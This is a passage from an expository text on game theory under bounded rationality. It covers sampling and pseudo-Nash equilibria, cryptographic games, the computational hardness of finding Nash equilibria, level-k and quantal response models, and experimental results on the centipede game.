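| Share who cooperate | 0% | 26% | 13% | 0% |

With three trials, meeting one cooperator only makes cooperating tie with defecting, at 3 to 3. With four or more, one such meeting isn't enough to make cooperating look better, so a small group of cooperators dies out. Players who run more trials therefore end up defecting, as they would in Nash equilibrium.

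For other payoffs, Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the cooperation rate settles between 28% and 50% if a player's gain from defecting alone and loss from cooperating alone are both below limits that depend on the number of trials. They compare their theory with a survey of 29 laboratory sessions of the single-round game, in which people cooperated 37% of the time on average. In those sessions, as in the theory for two or three trials, cooperation fell as the loss from cooperating alone grew but didn't depend on the gain from defecting alone.

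The theory matches the data less closely than the averages suggest. With two trials, it predicts some cooperation only if a player loses less by cooperating alone than they gain from mutual cooperation, both measured from the mutual-defection payoff. In the middle session of the 29, the loss and gain were equal, the point at which the predicted cooperation rate drops to zero.

### Testing whole strategies in the centipede

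In the six-move centipede game, a newcomer in the role of player 1 tests each of the four strategies that lead to different play. Taking at move 1 earns 0.40. Any other strategy earns 0.20 if player 2 takes at move 2, and at least 0.80 otherwise. Taking at move 1 therefore does best only if player 2 happens to take at move 2 against all three other strategies.

With one trial per strategy, the game has a sampling equilibrium in which play ends as follows:

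| Play ends at | Moves 1–2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1% | 11% | 29% | 33% | 16% | 10% |

Player 1 earns 5.67 on average and player 2 earns 4.25, compared with 0.40 and 0.10 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that the chance that player 1 takes on the first move falls to zero as the game gets longer. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) report in *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* that if players test each strategy once, almost any starting population reaches a stable pattern in which play ends near the last few moves, however long the game is. If players test each strategy many times, the population's behaviour cycles instead of settling.

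Osborne and Rubinstein are cautious about calling this a solution to the centipede puzzle. When player 2 tests "take at move 2" against someone who takes at move 1, player 2 gets 0.10 and counts this against the strategy, even though the game ended before player 2 could move. Anyone who understood the rules would ignore that trial. The result therefore applies only to players who don't notice how their strategy and the other player's combine to produce the outcome.

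### Sampling what others do

Players who know the payoffs can sample other people's behaviour instead of their own results. *Statistical Inference in Games* (Salant and Cherry, 2020) studies players who each observe a few others, estimate how common an action is, and choose the best response to that estimate. In equilibrium, the observations come from the behaviour that these choices produce. The model extends a later concept of Osborne and Rubinstein's by allowing many methods of estimation, such as taking the sample average at face value or combining it with earlier beliefs.

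This kind of sampling never leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who knows the payoffs defects whatever the sample contains, because defecting is better against both cooperators and defectors. The cooperation that Arigapudi and colleagues find arises because players compare results from play against different opponents.

Small samples matter when the best choice depends on what others do. Suppose people decide whether to drive to work. Their benefits from driving are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share α of people drive, congestion costs each driver α⁴. In the Nash equilibrium, 72% drive. Now suppose each person observes one other person and assumes that everyone does the same. Those who see a driver expect a cost of 1 and don't drive, while those who see a non-driver expect no congestion and drive. In equilibrium, the share who drive therefore equals the share who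 don't, so half the population drives. With two observations about 60% drive, and with three about 64% do.

Fewer people drive than in the Nash equilibrium because the cost rises ever more steeply with congestion. Overestimating congestion therefore raises the expected cost by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. With one observation, each person's decision depends entirely on whom they happen to see and not on how much they would benefit from driving, so the people who drive may not be those who would benefit most. Salant and Cherry prove that games like this one have exactly one equilibrium for each sample size and method of estimation. If the method becomes accurate with enough data, the equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium as the samples grow.

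### Comparing averages over m plays

In a sampling equilibrium, different people draw different conclusions from their trials. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which Psomas and colleagues propose for games that use cryptography, asks instead whether a deviation would look better reliably. Imagine playing the game m times with player i's current strategy and m times with a deviation, while the others keep their strategies. Write Ū for the average payoff from the current strategy and Ū′ for the average from the deviation. A profile is an (m, ε)-pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every deviation,

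Pr[Ū′ ≥ Ū] − Pr[Ū ≥ Ū′] ≤ ε.

Ties add equally to both probabilities, so they cancel out. Here the tolerance ε is a difference between probabilities, whereas in an epsilon-equilibrium it is an amount of payoff.

Suppose that staying with the current strategy always pays 1, and that deviating pays 100 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. Deviating pays 2 on average, so staying is not a Nash equilibrium. In a test of fewer than 100 plays, the deviation looks better if it pays off at least once. The probability that it never pays off in m plays is 0.98ᵐ, which is 50.3% for 34 plays and 49.3% for 35. With ε = 0, staying is therefore stable for a player who compares up to 34 plays and unstable for one who compares 35 or more. Raising ε to 0.1 extends the limit to 39 plays.

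More plays don't always make the better strategy more likely to come out ahead. After 99 plays, a single payoff of 100 is enough to put the deviation ahead, and the difference between the two probabilities is 0.73. After 101 plays, the deviation needs two such payoffs, and the difference falls to 0.20.

Pseudo-Nash equilibrium does not support cooperation in either the ten-round dilemma or the centipede. In the dilemma, defecting only in round 10 against a grim trigger earns 32 instead of 30 every time, so playing each strategy once reveals the gain. In the centipede, if both players would otherwise pass throughout, playing each strategy once also reveals player 2's gain from taking at move 6. A player with a limited number of tests can overlook a gain only if it depends on chance, whereas epsilon-equilibrium lets players pass up guaranteed gains as long as they are small.

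The definition also compares deviations with staying one at a time. Suppose staying gives a payoff of 1, and each of a hundred possible deviations gives 10 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Each deviation looks worse than staying in 98% of single-play comparisons, so staying is stable for m = 1. But a player who tried all hundred once would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that looked better. A player who searches for improvements by trial and error may therefore leave a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. In the full ten-round dilemma, there are far too many strategies for a player to try them all.

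### Games that grow

For a sequence of games of increasing size n, Psomas and colleagues let the number of plays grow and the tolerance shrink. For every player, every deviation and every power c of at least 1, there must be a larger power d such that, for all large enough n, averages over nᵈ plays satisfy

Pr[Ū′ ≥ Ū] − Pr[Ū ≥ Ū′] < 1/nᶜ.

Because c can be arbitrarily large and d must be larger than c, the comparisons eventually use more plays than any given power of n. They therefore detect any gain that shows up reliably in some polynomial number of plays, but they can miss a gain that has a negligible chance of appearing.

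In a single fixed game, n affects only the number of plays and the tolerance. Psomas and colleagues prove that if payoffs are bounded, the pseudo-Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly its Nash equilibria. The proof has two cases:

- **The averages differ in the long run.** Suppose the expected payoffs of two strategies differ by Δ, and payoffs vary by at most R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far sample averages stray, implies that the worse strategy has the higher average with probability at most 4 exp(−mΔ²/8R²). With enough plays, the better strategy almost always looks better.
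- **The expected payoffs are equal.** The Berry–Esseen theorem describes how quickly the distribution of an average approaches a bell curve. It implies that each strategy comes out ahead about half the time, and that the difference shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √m. With n to the power 2c + 2 plays, this is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

In the example with a 2% chance of 100, staying is therefore not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium under the formal definition, although it is stable for a player limited to 34 plays. The Hoeffding bound guarantees that deviating will look better at least half the time only after about 166,000 plays, although 35 are enough.

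The two concepts can differ in a growing sequence of games. Suppose that in game n, staying gives a payoff of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while deviating gives 4ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and 0 otherwise. Deviating then earns 2ⁿ on average, compared with 1 for staying. But when n is 100, the chance of seeing the large payoff even once in a million tries is less than one in 10²⁴, so the player almost certainly sees only zeros from deviating and stays.

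### When tiny chances of breaking a code matter

Cryptographic games can have payoffs of this kind. Psomas and colleagues analyse a guessing game in which player 1 commits to a string of n bits and player 2 tries to guess it. Player 1 pays player 2 an amount that starts at 1 and doubles with each correct bit, so a perfect guess earns 2ⁿ. If player 1 uses a perfectly secure envelope, choosing bits at random is a Nash equilibrium.

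With a real commitment scheme, player 2 can also try to break the code. Suppose a polynomial-time program succeeds with probability 1 in 2 to the power n/2, which is negligible. For n = 100, this is less than one chance in 10¹⁵. But success gives a payoff of 2ⁿ, so trying raises player 2's expected payoff by about 2 to the power n/2. Random guessing is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, or an ε-equilibrium for any fixed ε once n is large enough. It is also not a computational Nash equilibrium, which allows only negligible gains in expected payoff.

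Nobody knows whether such a program exists for a given scheme. The usual security assumption is only that the chance of success is negligible, and a negligible chance multiplied by 2ⁿ could be large. That assumption therefore isn't enough to prove that random guessing is a computational Nash equilibrium. Random guessing is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, because a success is unlikely in any polynomial number of plays.

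The same problem can change the bids in an auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is normally best. In Psomas and colleagues' version, bidders can also earn a reward R if they learn which rival values the item most. The auctioneer receives the bids as commitments, shuffles them, and publicly opens only the second-highest. A perfect shuffle reveals nothing about who made that bid.

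In practice, the auctioneer uses a pseudorandom shuffle, which a program might reverse with negligible probability. Suppose a bidder values the item at 60, the rival who wants it most values it at 100, and all the others bid honestly. If the first bidder makes an enormous bid, they win and pay 100, losing 40. But the auctioneer now opens the rival's bid. If trying to reverse the shuffle improves the bidder's chance of identifying the rival by one in a trillion, the plan is profitable when R is more than 40 trillion, so honest bidding is not a Nash equilibrium. In any realistic number of plays, though, the bidder would see only the losses of 40, and honest bidding remains a pseudo-Nash equilibrium as the shuffle becomes more secure.

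Psomas and colleagues also analyze a version of secret sharing in which three players make repeated attempts to learn the secret, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/27. If the players agree to stop after n attempts, one of them can again gain by withholding a share in the last attempt. With n = 1,000, the chance of reaching that attempt is about 4 in 10¹⁷. But Psomas and colleagues let the value of the secret grow as 2ⁿ, so the expected gain also grows with n. The agreement is therefore neither an epsilon-equilibrium nor a computational Nash equilibrium, but it is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

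That doesn't answer Kol and Naor's objection to protocols with a known end, because the comparison uses whole plays from the beginning and doesn't test what players would do if they reached the last attempt.

### Replacing ideal cryptography with real protocols

Psomas and colleagues' main theorem lets a game theorist analyse a game with perfect envelopes or shuffles and then replace them with real protocols. A pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game remains one, with each player using the protocol wherever the original strategy used the ideal device, under these conditions:

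- Players choose their strategies simultaneously, and every strategy is a polynomial-time program that may use random numbers.
- An efficient program can compute the payoffs, which depend on the results in the same way in both games.
- The protocol securely replaces the ideal device when any one player departs from it.

The last condition means that every polynomial-time deviation from the protocol by one player has a matching polynomial-time way of using the ideal device. No efficient test can distinguish the results of the two, except with negligible probability.

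The proof resembles the one for computational Nash equilibrium. If some deviation looked reliably better in the real game, its counterpart in the ideal game would too, because comparing averages over many plays is itself an efficient test. The original profile would then not have been a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

The theorem covers protocols whose security depends on facts about the world, such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem. It doesn't cover protocols that are secure only if most participants behave honestly, because players may have a reason to be dishonest. Psomas and colleagues give the example of a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. If a payment depends on how quickly someone finishes a task, as measured by the record's timestamps, the people who maintain the record may profit by changing the timestamps.

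### Rare disasters and cycles

A player who tests a deviation only a few times can miss rare disasters as well as rare windfalls. Suppose staying pays 1, while deviating pays 1.1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 otherwise. Deviating loses 8.91 on average, so staying is a Nash equilibrium. But the deviation looks better whenever the sample contains no disaster, which happens with probability 0.99ᵐ for a sample of m plays. This probability stays above one half up to 68 plays. With ε = 0, a player who compares 68 plays or fewer therefore leaves the safe strategy, and staying looks better more often than not only from 69 plays onwards. If the trials are real rather than simulated, a player who tests the deviation 69 times ends up about 680 worse off on average than by staying.

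In growing games, no polynomial number of trials corrects the mistake if the disaster becomes rarer and larger quickly enough. Suppose deviating pays 1.1 but loses 4ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. The expected loss is about 2ⁿ, yet players would almost never see a disaster in their comparisons, so staying is not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. Under an informal version of Psomas and colleagues' theorem, every Nash equilibrium of an ideal game becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the real one. This example shows that the claim needs a limit on payoffs. The formal theorem avoids the problem by starting from a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is enough if the ideal game has fixed, bounded payoffs.

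Psomas and colleagues count it as an advantage that the size of very unlikely payoffs doesn't matter. Ignoring their size makes sense as a prediction about players who learn only from experience, but it is a poor guide to what a player should do, because someone who knows a disaster is possible can avoid it without having seen one.

Comparisons of small samples can also go round in a circle. Consider three strategies, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

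| Strategy | Possible payoffs | Beats, in a single play |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, with probability 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, with probability 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, with probability 5/9 |

All three have an average payoff of 5, so a player in a Nash equilibrium could use any of them. But with one play per comparison, each strategy loses to one of the others with probability 5/9 and beats it with probability 4/9. If ε is less than 1/9, none of the three is stable on its own, and a player who always switches to the apparent improvement goes from A to C to B and back to A. Choosing one of the three at random before every play removes the cycle, because none of them has an advantage over the mixture.

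Replacing the 9 in strategy A with 90 raises A's average payoff to 32 but doesn't change any of these comparisons. A player could therefore leave a strategy that averages 32 for one that averages 5. With enough plays, A would look better than both others, and the cycle would disappear.

### Whole plays and moves ahead

Psomas and colleagues describe a pseudo-Nash player as someone who can think through at most m iterations of a game. Each iteration is a complete play from the first move to the last, rather than one move of lookahead, so the player learns the final payoff and doesn't need an evaluation function.

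A short-sighted player can discover a mistake by playing the game through once. When both players in the six-move centipede game look two moves ahead and average over the possible endings, player 2 passes at move 4 and gets 1.60. If player 2 played the game once planning to take at move 4, they would get 3.20 and see that taking is better.

Lookahead works better than sampling when a payoff is only a few moves away but unlikely. In the example with a 2% chance of 100, a player who knows the probabilities and looks one move ahead can calculate that deviating is worth 2. A player who knows nothing about the probabilities and relies on 34 complete plays will more often than not conclude that staying is better.

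To compare whole plays, a player must be able to restart the game many times against opponents who keep the same strategies, or to simulate those opponents with programs. A chess player in the middle of a tournament game can do neither, but can still look a few moves ahead.

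## Does equilibrium make sense for players who cannot compute it?

A profile can be stable even if nobody could have computed it. Under the definitions so far, a profile that the players already use is an equilibrium if no player would deviate from it. These definitions don't cover how hard it is to find an equilibrium, to check that a given profile is one, or to play one's own part in it.

Playing a strategy, checking whether another would do better, and finding an equilibrium can differ greatly in difficulty. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a two-state machine can play grim trigger. To check whether anything does better against it, one can compare the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, because those moves determine grim trigger's replies. Searching for an equilibrium by trying pairs of strategies would mean considering 2 to the power 349,525 strategies for each player. Backward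 induction avoids that search here, but many games have no such shortcut. In chess, a program can play its own part quickly, yet nobody can check whether some other strategy would beat it.

### Finding an equilibrium

Suppose two players choose simultaneously and a table lists their payoffs for every combination of actions. John Nash proved that such a game always has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. Finding an equilibrium belongs to a class of search problems called PPAD, whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find.

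The standard example of such a problem involves a vast network of points joined by one-way lines. Each point has at most one line coming in and at most one going out, and an efficient program computes the neighbours of any point. Given one point with a line going out but none coming in, the task is to find another point with exactly one line attached. One must exist, because the network is finite and a path from the first point can never run back into itself. But if the points have labels of 100 binary digits, the path may be about 10³⁰ steps long.

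A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if an efficient method for solving it would give one for every problem in the class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a four-player game, with tiny errors allowed, is PPAD-complete. Others extended the result to three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two (*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, 2007). According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the two-player proof constructs a game in which every equilibrium simulates the program behind such a puzzle, one logic gate at a time.

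*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a technical reason why finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete: NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. The answer is not obvious when the question is whether a game has an equilibrium with particular properties. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) notes that many such questions are NP-hard even with two players. Players who want a good equilibrium may therefore have a harder task than players who will accept any.

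All these hardness results depend on certain widely believed assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of them brings us closer to knowing whether P equals NP.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Some three-player games have a single equilibrium whose probabilities are all irrational numbers, so a computer can't write it down exactly as fractions. Researchers therefore ask how small ε can be if an efficient algorithm must find an ε-equilibrium. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so every profile is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1.

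With two players, ε = 0.5 is easy to reach. Let A be any action for player 1, B player 2's best response to A, and C player 1's best response to B. Player 2 plays B, and player 1 plays A or C with equal probability. Each player's action is a best response to the other's with probability at least one half and loses at most 1 otherwise, so neither player can gain more than 0.5 by deviating. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowers the figure to about 0.31.

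A slower method can reach any ε above zero. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game with N actions each has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes over only about (log N)/ε² actions. The number of steps needed to try all such mixtures is N raised to roughly that power. The exponent grows slowly with the number of actions, but halving ε quadruples it.

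*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Aviad Rubinstein, 2016) proves that for some fixed ε no algorithm can do much better, assuming that the line puzzle takes close to exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends this result to an ε that shrinks as the game grows, by also assuming a second conjecture. An OpenAI preprint reports a proof of that conjecture. Other preprints, by OpenAI and by the AI model Claude, report algorithms that would refute the exponential time hypothesis for ordinary logic problems, but these algorithms save too little time to contradict the assumption about the line puzzle.

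With more players, even a very rough approximation to equilibrium can be too hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves under the same assumption that for every fixed ε below 1, there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an ε-equilibrium. The proof turns a hard game into a larger one in which average payoffs are close to zero under every strategy profile. Unless a profile reveals an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player in the larger game can earn almost 1 by deviating.

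### Avoiding only the worst response

The problem may be hard because players must play nearly optimally. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a much weaker requirement, that each player avoid only an action that is strictly worse than all their others. In the games it considers, each player picks one definite action and a circuit computes the payoffs. A payoff table would be too large to use, because 1,000 players with ten actions each have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of actions.

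Some games have no profile in which every player avoids a worst response. When each player has two actions, avoiding the worst is the same as choosing the best, so matching pennies has no such profile. Ahunbay and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of actions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, as it is for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Checking a proposed profile is still easy because it takes one payoff calculation for each action of each player, or 10,000 calculations for 1,000 players with ten actions each.

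The problem is hard because every player must be satisfied at once, and a change that helps one player can make another's action a worst response. If each player chooses at random among ten actions, on average at least 90% of players avoid their worst response. An efficient randomised algorithm can find a profile that achieves this 90%, but finding one that achieves 91% is NP-hard. If players must instead choose a best response, the threshold is 10%.

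One exception is a class of games in which each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours in a network. These games always have a strategy profile in which no player chooses a worst response, and such a profile is easy to find, but finding a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is still hard.

### The regress

Models of limited players replace the original game with one in which players choose the best strategy they can use, given their limits or the payoff they lose by computing. But a player who can't find the best action may not be able to find the best program for choosing actions either. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects that this new problem is typically harder than the original one.

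The nine-state player in the ten-round dilemma, for example, has 162⁹, or about 8 × 10¹⁹, machines to choose from, because each state prescribes one of two actions and has nine possible successors after each of the opponent's two moves. A player who compared them all would do far more work than an unlimited player, who could find the best reply to grim trigger by comparing 1,024 sequences of actions.

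Accounting for the effort players spend on this choice creates an infinite regress. In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem of deciding how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk's practical advice is to stop at F(P), although there is no logical reason to stop there rather than at another level.

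Machine games also don't count the computation a player needs to choose a program. Halpern and Pass defend this omission for cases where players know, from experience or analysis, how every program behaves on all relevant inputs.

Kroer and Sandholm consider it nonsensical to compute an equilibrium for a short-sighted player, because that player would have to reason about the whole game. They prefer to let the rational player commit to a strategy first. The short-sighted player still needs to know that strategy. This assumption is reasonable in one of their applications, where a population of cells adapts to a treatment without predicting anything.

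### Learning an equilibrium

Players who never calculate an equilibrium might still reach one through experience, as the newcomers in a sampling equilibrium do when they try each route to work. Evolution could also lead a population to an equilibrium if more successful strategies spread.

But learning is also a form of computation. If a simple learning process reached a close approximation to an equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps in every game, simulating it on a computer would solve a PPAD-complete problem efficiently. If no efficient method for such problems exists, every simple learning process must be slow or fail in some games. Learning could still be fast in the games people usually play.

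Even a process that is certain to reach an equilibrium can take too long. In a potential game, a single shared quantity rises whenever a player switches strategy to do better, so players who keep making such switches must eventually stop at an equilibrium. But Ahunbay and colleagues note that the number of switches can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Limited forecasts are easier to learn because there are fewer possibilities. In a game with two actions, a three-move forecast is one of only eight sequences. Jehiel's 1998 paper describes players who start out unsure which forecasts are correct but eventually learn. For a limited-forecast equilibrium, however, the forecasts must also be right for actions that players don't choose. Players can learn those forecasts from experience only if they sometimes take actions that look worse. Proposers in ultimatum bargaining who always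 offer half, for example, don't find out whether a lower offer would be accepted.

Learning how much to think is harder still. Conlisk points out that players would need a series of problems that stay difficult enough to require thought but are similar enough that the same amount of thought is right every time. They would also have to settle on that amount.

### A recommendation that players only check

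Another reply is that someone else can find the equilibrium. A designer might publish a protocol, and each player would then check that no deviation is profitable. For repeated games with encryption, Halpern and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for producing such protocols.

Checking a recommended strategy works well when players have a payoff table, since each only needs to compare the strategy with each available action. It works badly in chess, where it requires searching the game tree. In a cryptographic game, a player can't test every polynomial-time program, but can rely on a proof that any profitable deviation would break the encryption. Similarly, the short argument that a machine with nine states can't count to ten means a player doesn't have to compare 8 × 10¹⁹ machines.

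Even when players can easily check a recommendation, each must expect the others to follow the same one. If two drivers approaching each other receive different advice about which side of the road to use, each may have an equilibrium strategy, but they will still crash. Players also can't learn from checking whether a better equilibrium exists.

The designer may be the right person to do the optimising. In research on artificial agents, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a shift from selecting actions to selecting programs. A designer with plenty of time can look for a good program for a machine that will have little. The regress then applies to the designer, who may be better able to stop it at a sensible point.

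### An equilibrium that only the analyst computes

Finally, an equilibrium may describe what players do without describing how they decide. Lipman (1991) uses this idea in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* to answer the regress.

In an example based on Lipman's, a player can take $100 or choose a second prize, which is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Suppose the player thinks the two cases are equally likely. Either choice is worth $100 on average, but finding out first would raise the average to $150, so a test is worth up to $50. If the player thinks a calculator has an even chance of completing the test, trying it is worth up to $25. The player could also buy a book of better methods, but that option has its own uncertainties.

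Lipman starts with the available actions and adds every way of resolving the player's uncertainty about them. These additions create new uncertainty, and so more options. Repeating this step infinitely many times, and continuing beyond that if necessary, eventually produces a set of options that already includes every way of refining the player's view of it. The player chooses whichever option in this set looks best. Only the analyst goes through the stages, in order to build a complete model.

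This shows that a theory can assume optimal choice of decision procedures without contradicting itself. It doesn't show that people think this way, and Conlisk doubts that the limit of such a sequence would describe a real decision-maker. Lipman's model also has only one decision-maker. In a game, the analyst would also have to specify how each player perceives the others' choices, and could face the same PPAD-complete search as the players. An analyst who already has a candidate, such as a pattern of behaviour seen in a market, only has to check whether it is an equilibrium.

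### Players who underestimate each other

In a Nash equilibrium, players choose best responses to their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the others do. Several models drop one of these requirements. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) drops both and treats each further level of reasoning as additional information processing.

In level-k reasoning, players best respond to their beliefs about others, but those beliefs can be wrong. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others and is usually assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is level 1, and so on.

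The usual example is a guessing game. Everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0, because if everyone named the same higher number, a player could win alone by naming a slightly lower one. Level-0 guesses average 50, so level-1 players guess 33.3 and level-2 players guess 22.2.

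The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, lets players expect a mixture of lower levels. A level-k player knows the relative shares of levels 0 to k − 1 but overlooks everyone at level k or above. The share at level k is usually

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average level. If τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to guess 33.3, for an overall average of 40, and guesses 26.7.

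| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In this cognitive hierarchy the group's actual average is 33.5, so the best guess is 22.3. Almost everyone would gain by changing their number, but players above level 0 don't see this because each is wrong about how the others play. These models therefore predict what players do before they have seen the results, not what they would keep doing afterwards. They also avoid the search for an equilibrium, since a level-3 player needs three best-response calculations, one after another. But the analyst has to specify how level-0 players behave and how common each level is.

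### Depth of reasoning and depth of lookahead

Level-k reasoning also applies to games with several moves. Suppose level-0 players in the six-move centipede toss a coin at every move. At move 5, a level-1 player 1 can take 6.40 or pass for an equal chance of 3.20 and 25.60, which averages 14.40, and so passes. Repeating such calculations gives these plans:

| Level of both players | Player 1 plans to take at | Player 2 plans to take at | Game ends at |
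|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Move 6 | Move 6 |
| 2 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Move 5 |
| 3 | Move 5 | Move 4 | Move 4 |
| 4 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 3 |
| 5 | Move 3 | Move 2 | Move 2 |
| 6 | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 1 |

Players who look k moves ahead and average over the possible endings stop at the same moves as level-k players, but for a different reason. A level-1 player sees every payoff to the end of the game but wrongly believes that the opponent chooses moves by coin toss. A player who sees one move ahead may believe the opponent plays well but doesn't see the later payoffs. The guessing game separates the two limitations because it has only one move, so lookahead plays no part. Lilico's problem with a hidden loss has a single player, so only lookahead matters.

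In a sequential cognitive hierarchy, players can also learn about each other during play. Suppose player 2 is level 2 and initially believes there is a 40% chance that player 1 is level 0 and a 60% chance that player 1 is level 1. Level-0 players pass half the time and level-1 players always pass, so if player 1 passes at move 1, player 2 revises these chances to 25% and 75%. Player 2's own level stays the same.

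### Players who make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps correct beliefs but drops exact best responses. Players make mistakes, and they make costly ones less often. In the common logit version, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum covers all available actions b, and u(a) is the expected payoff from a when the others randomise in the same way. If λ = 0, players choose entirely at random. As λ grows, they come closer to choosing best responses. Because λ multiplies the payoffs, doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling λ.

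In a small guessing game, two players each name 0, 1 or 2. The player closer to two thirds of the average wins a prize of 1, and they share the prize if they tie. The lower number is always closer. With λ = 2, both players name 0 with probability 58%, 1 with probability 25% and 2 with probability 17%. Against this mixture, always naming 0 earns 0.71 on average, while playing the mixture earns 0.50. Either player could therefore gain 0.21 by switching to 0, so the profile is an epsilon-equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.21. With λ = 10, the probability of naming 0 rises to almost 99%.

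A player with N actions who follows the logit rule loses at most (ln N)/λ on average compared with a best response. A logit equilibrium with a large λ is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium with a small ε, so an efficient general method for finding such logit equilibria would also solve the hard approximation problems efficiently. Allowing mistakes doesn't remove the difficulty of reaching mutually consistent beliefs, though it may make behaviour more realistic.

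In the version for sequential games, players make mistakes at each move and take everyone's later mistakes into account, including their own. In the six-move centipede with λ = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking | 25% | 25% | 24% | 38% | 76% | 96% |

At move 6, player 2 passes by mistake 4% of the time. That raises the value of passing at move 5 from 3.20 to 4.08, so player 1 passes more often there, though taking is still better. At move 4, passing is then worth 4.21 to player 2, compared with 3.20 for taking. Passing is also better at every earlier move, so in this equilibrium a player who passes early is usually choosing correctly, and taking early is a mistake.

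## How far ahead do real players look?

Short lookahead, level-k reasoning and quantal response all predict that a centipede game will last for several moves. Since the early 1990s, economists have tested how long such games last among real players, but explaining the results is harder. Players may pass because they don't see the end of the game, because they hope their opponent doesn't see it, because they want both players to earn more, or because they make a mistake.

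### Where centipede games end

McKelvey and Palfrey recruited 138 undergraduates from Caltech and Pasadena City College. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, the students played for money over a computer network, kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice. One left with $75 after less than an hour. Only one student took at every opportunity, while nine always passed.

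*Erratum to: Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) lists how many of the 281 six-move games were still running at each move. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) reports the 29 first-round games separately.

| Game ends at | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 1% | 6% | 20% | 38% | 25% | 8% | 1% |
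| First round only | 0% | 10% | 10% | 31% | 34% | 10% | 3% |

If both players saw two moves and averaged over the possible endings, they would stop at move 5. Move 5 was the most common ending in the first round, though by only one game, but move 4 was more common over the whole experiment.

Players took earlier as they gained experience. In a four-move version, the share of games that had ended by move 2 rose from 28% in the first round to 58% in the last. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment and found that play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than in the original. A fixed lookahead depth can't explain this trend. Either players learned to look further ahead, or they learned how soon others would take.

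The length of the game matters too. If both players see k moves in the six-move game, it ends at move 7 − k, so each ending implies a depth. On this reading, counting games in which nobody took as 0, players saw an average of 2.9 moves in the six-move game and 2.2 in the four-move game.

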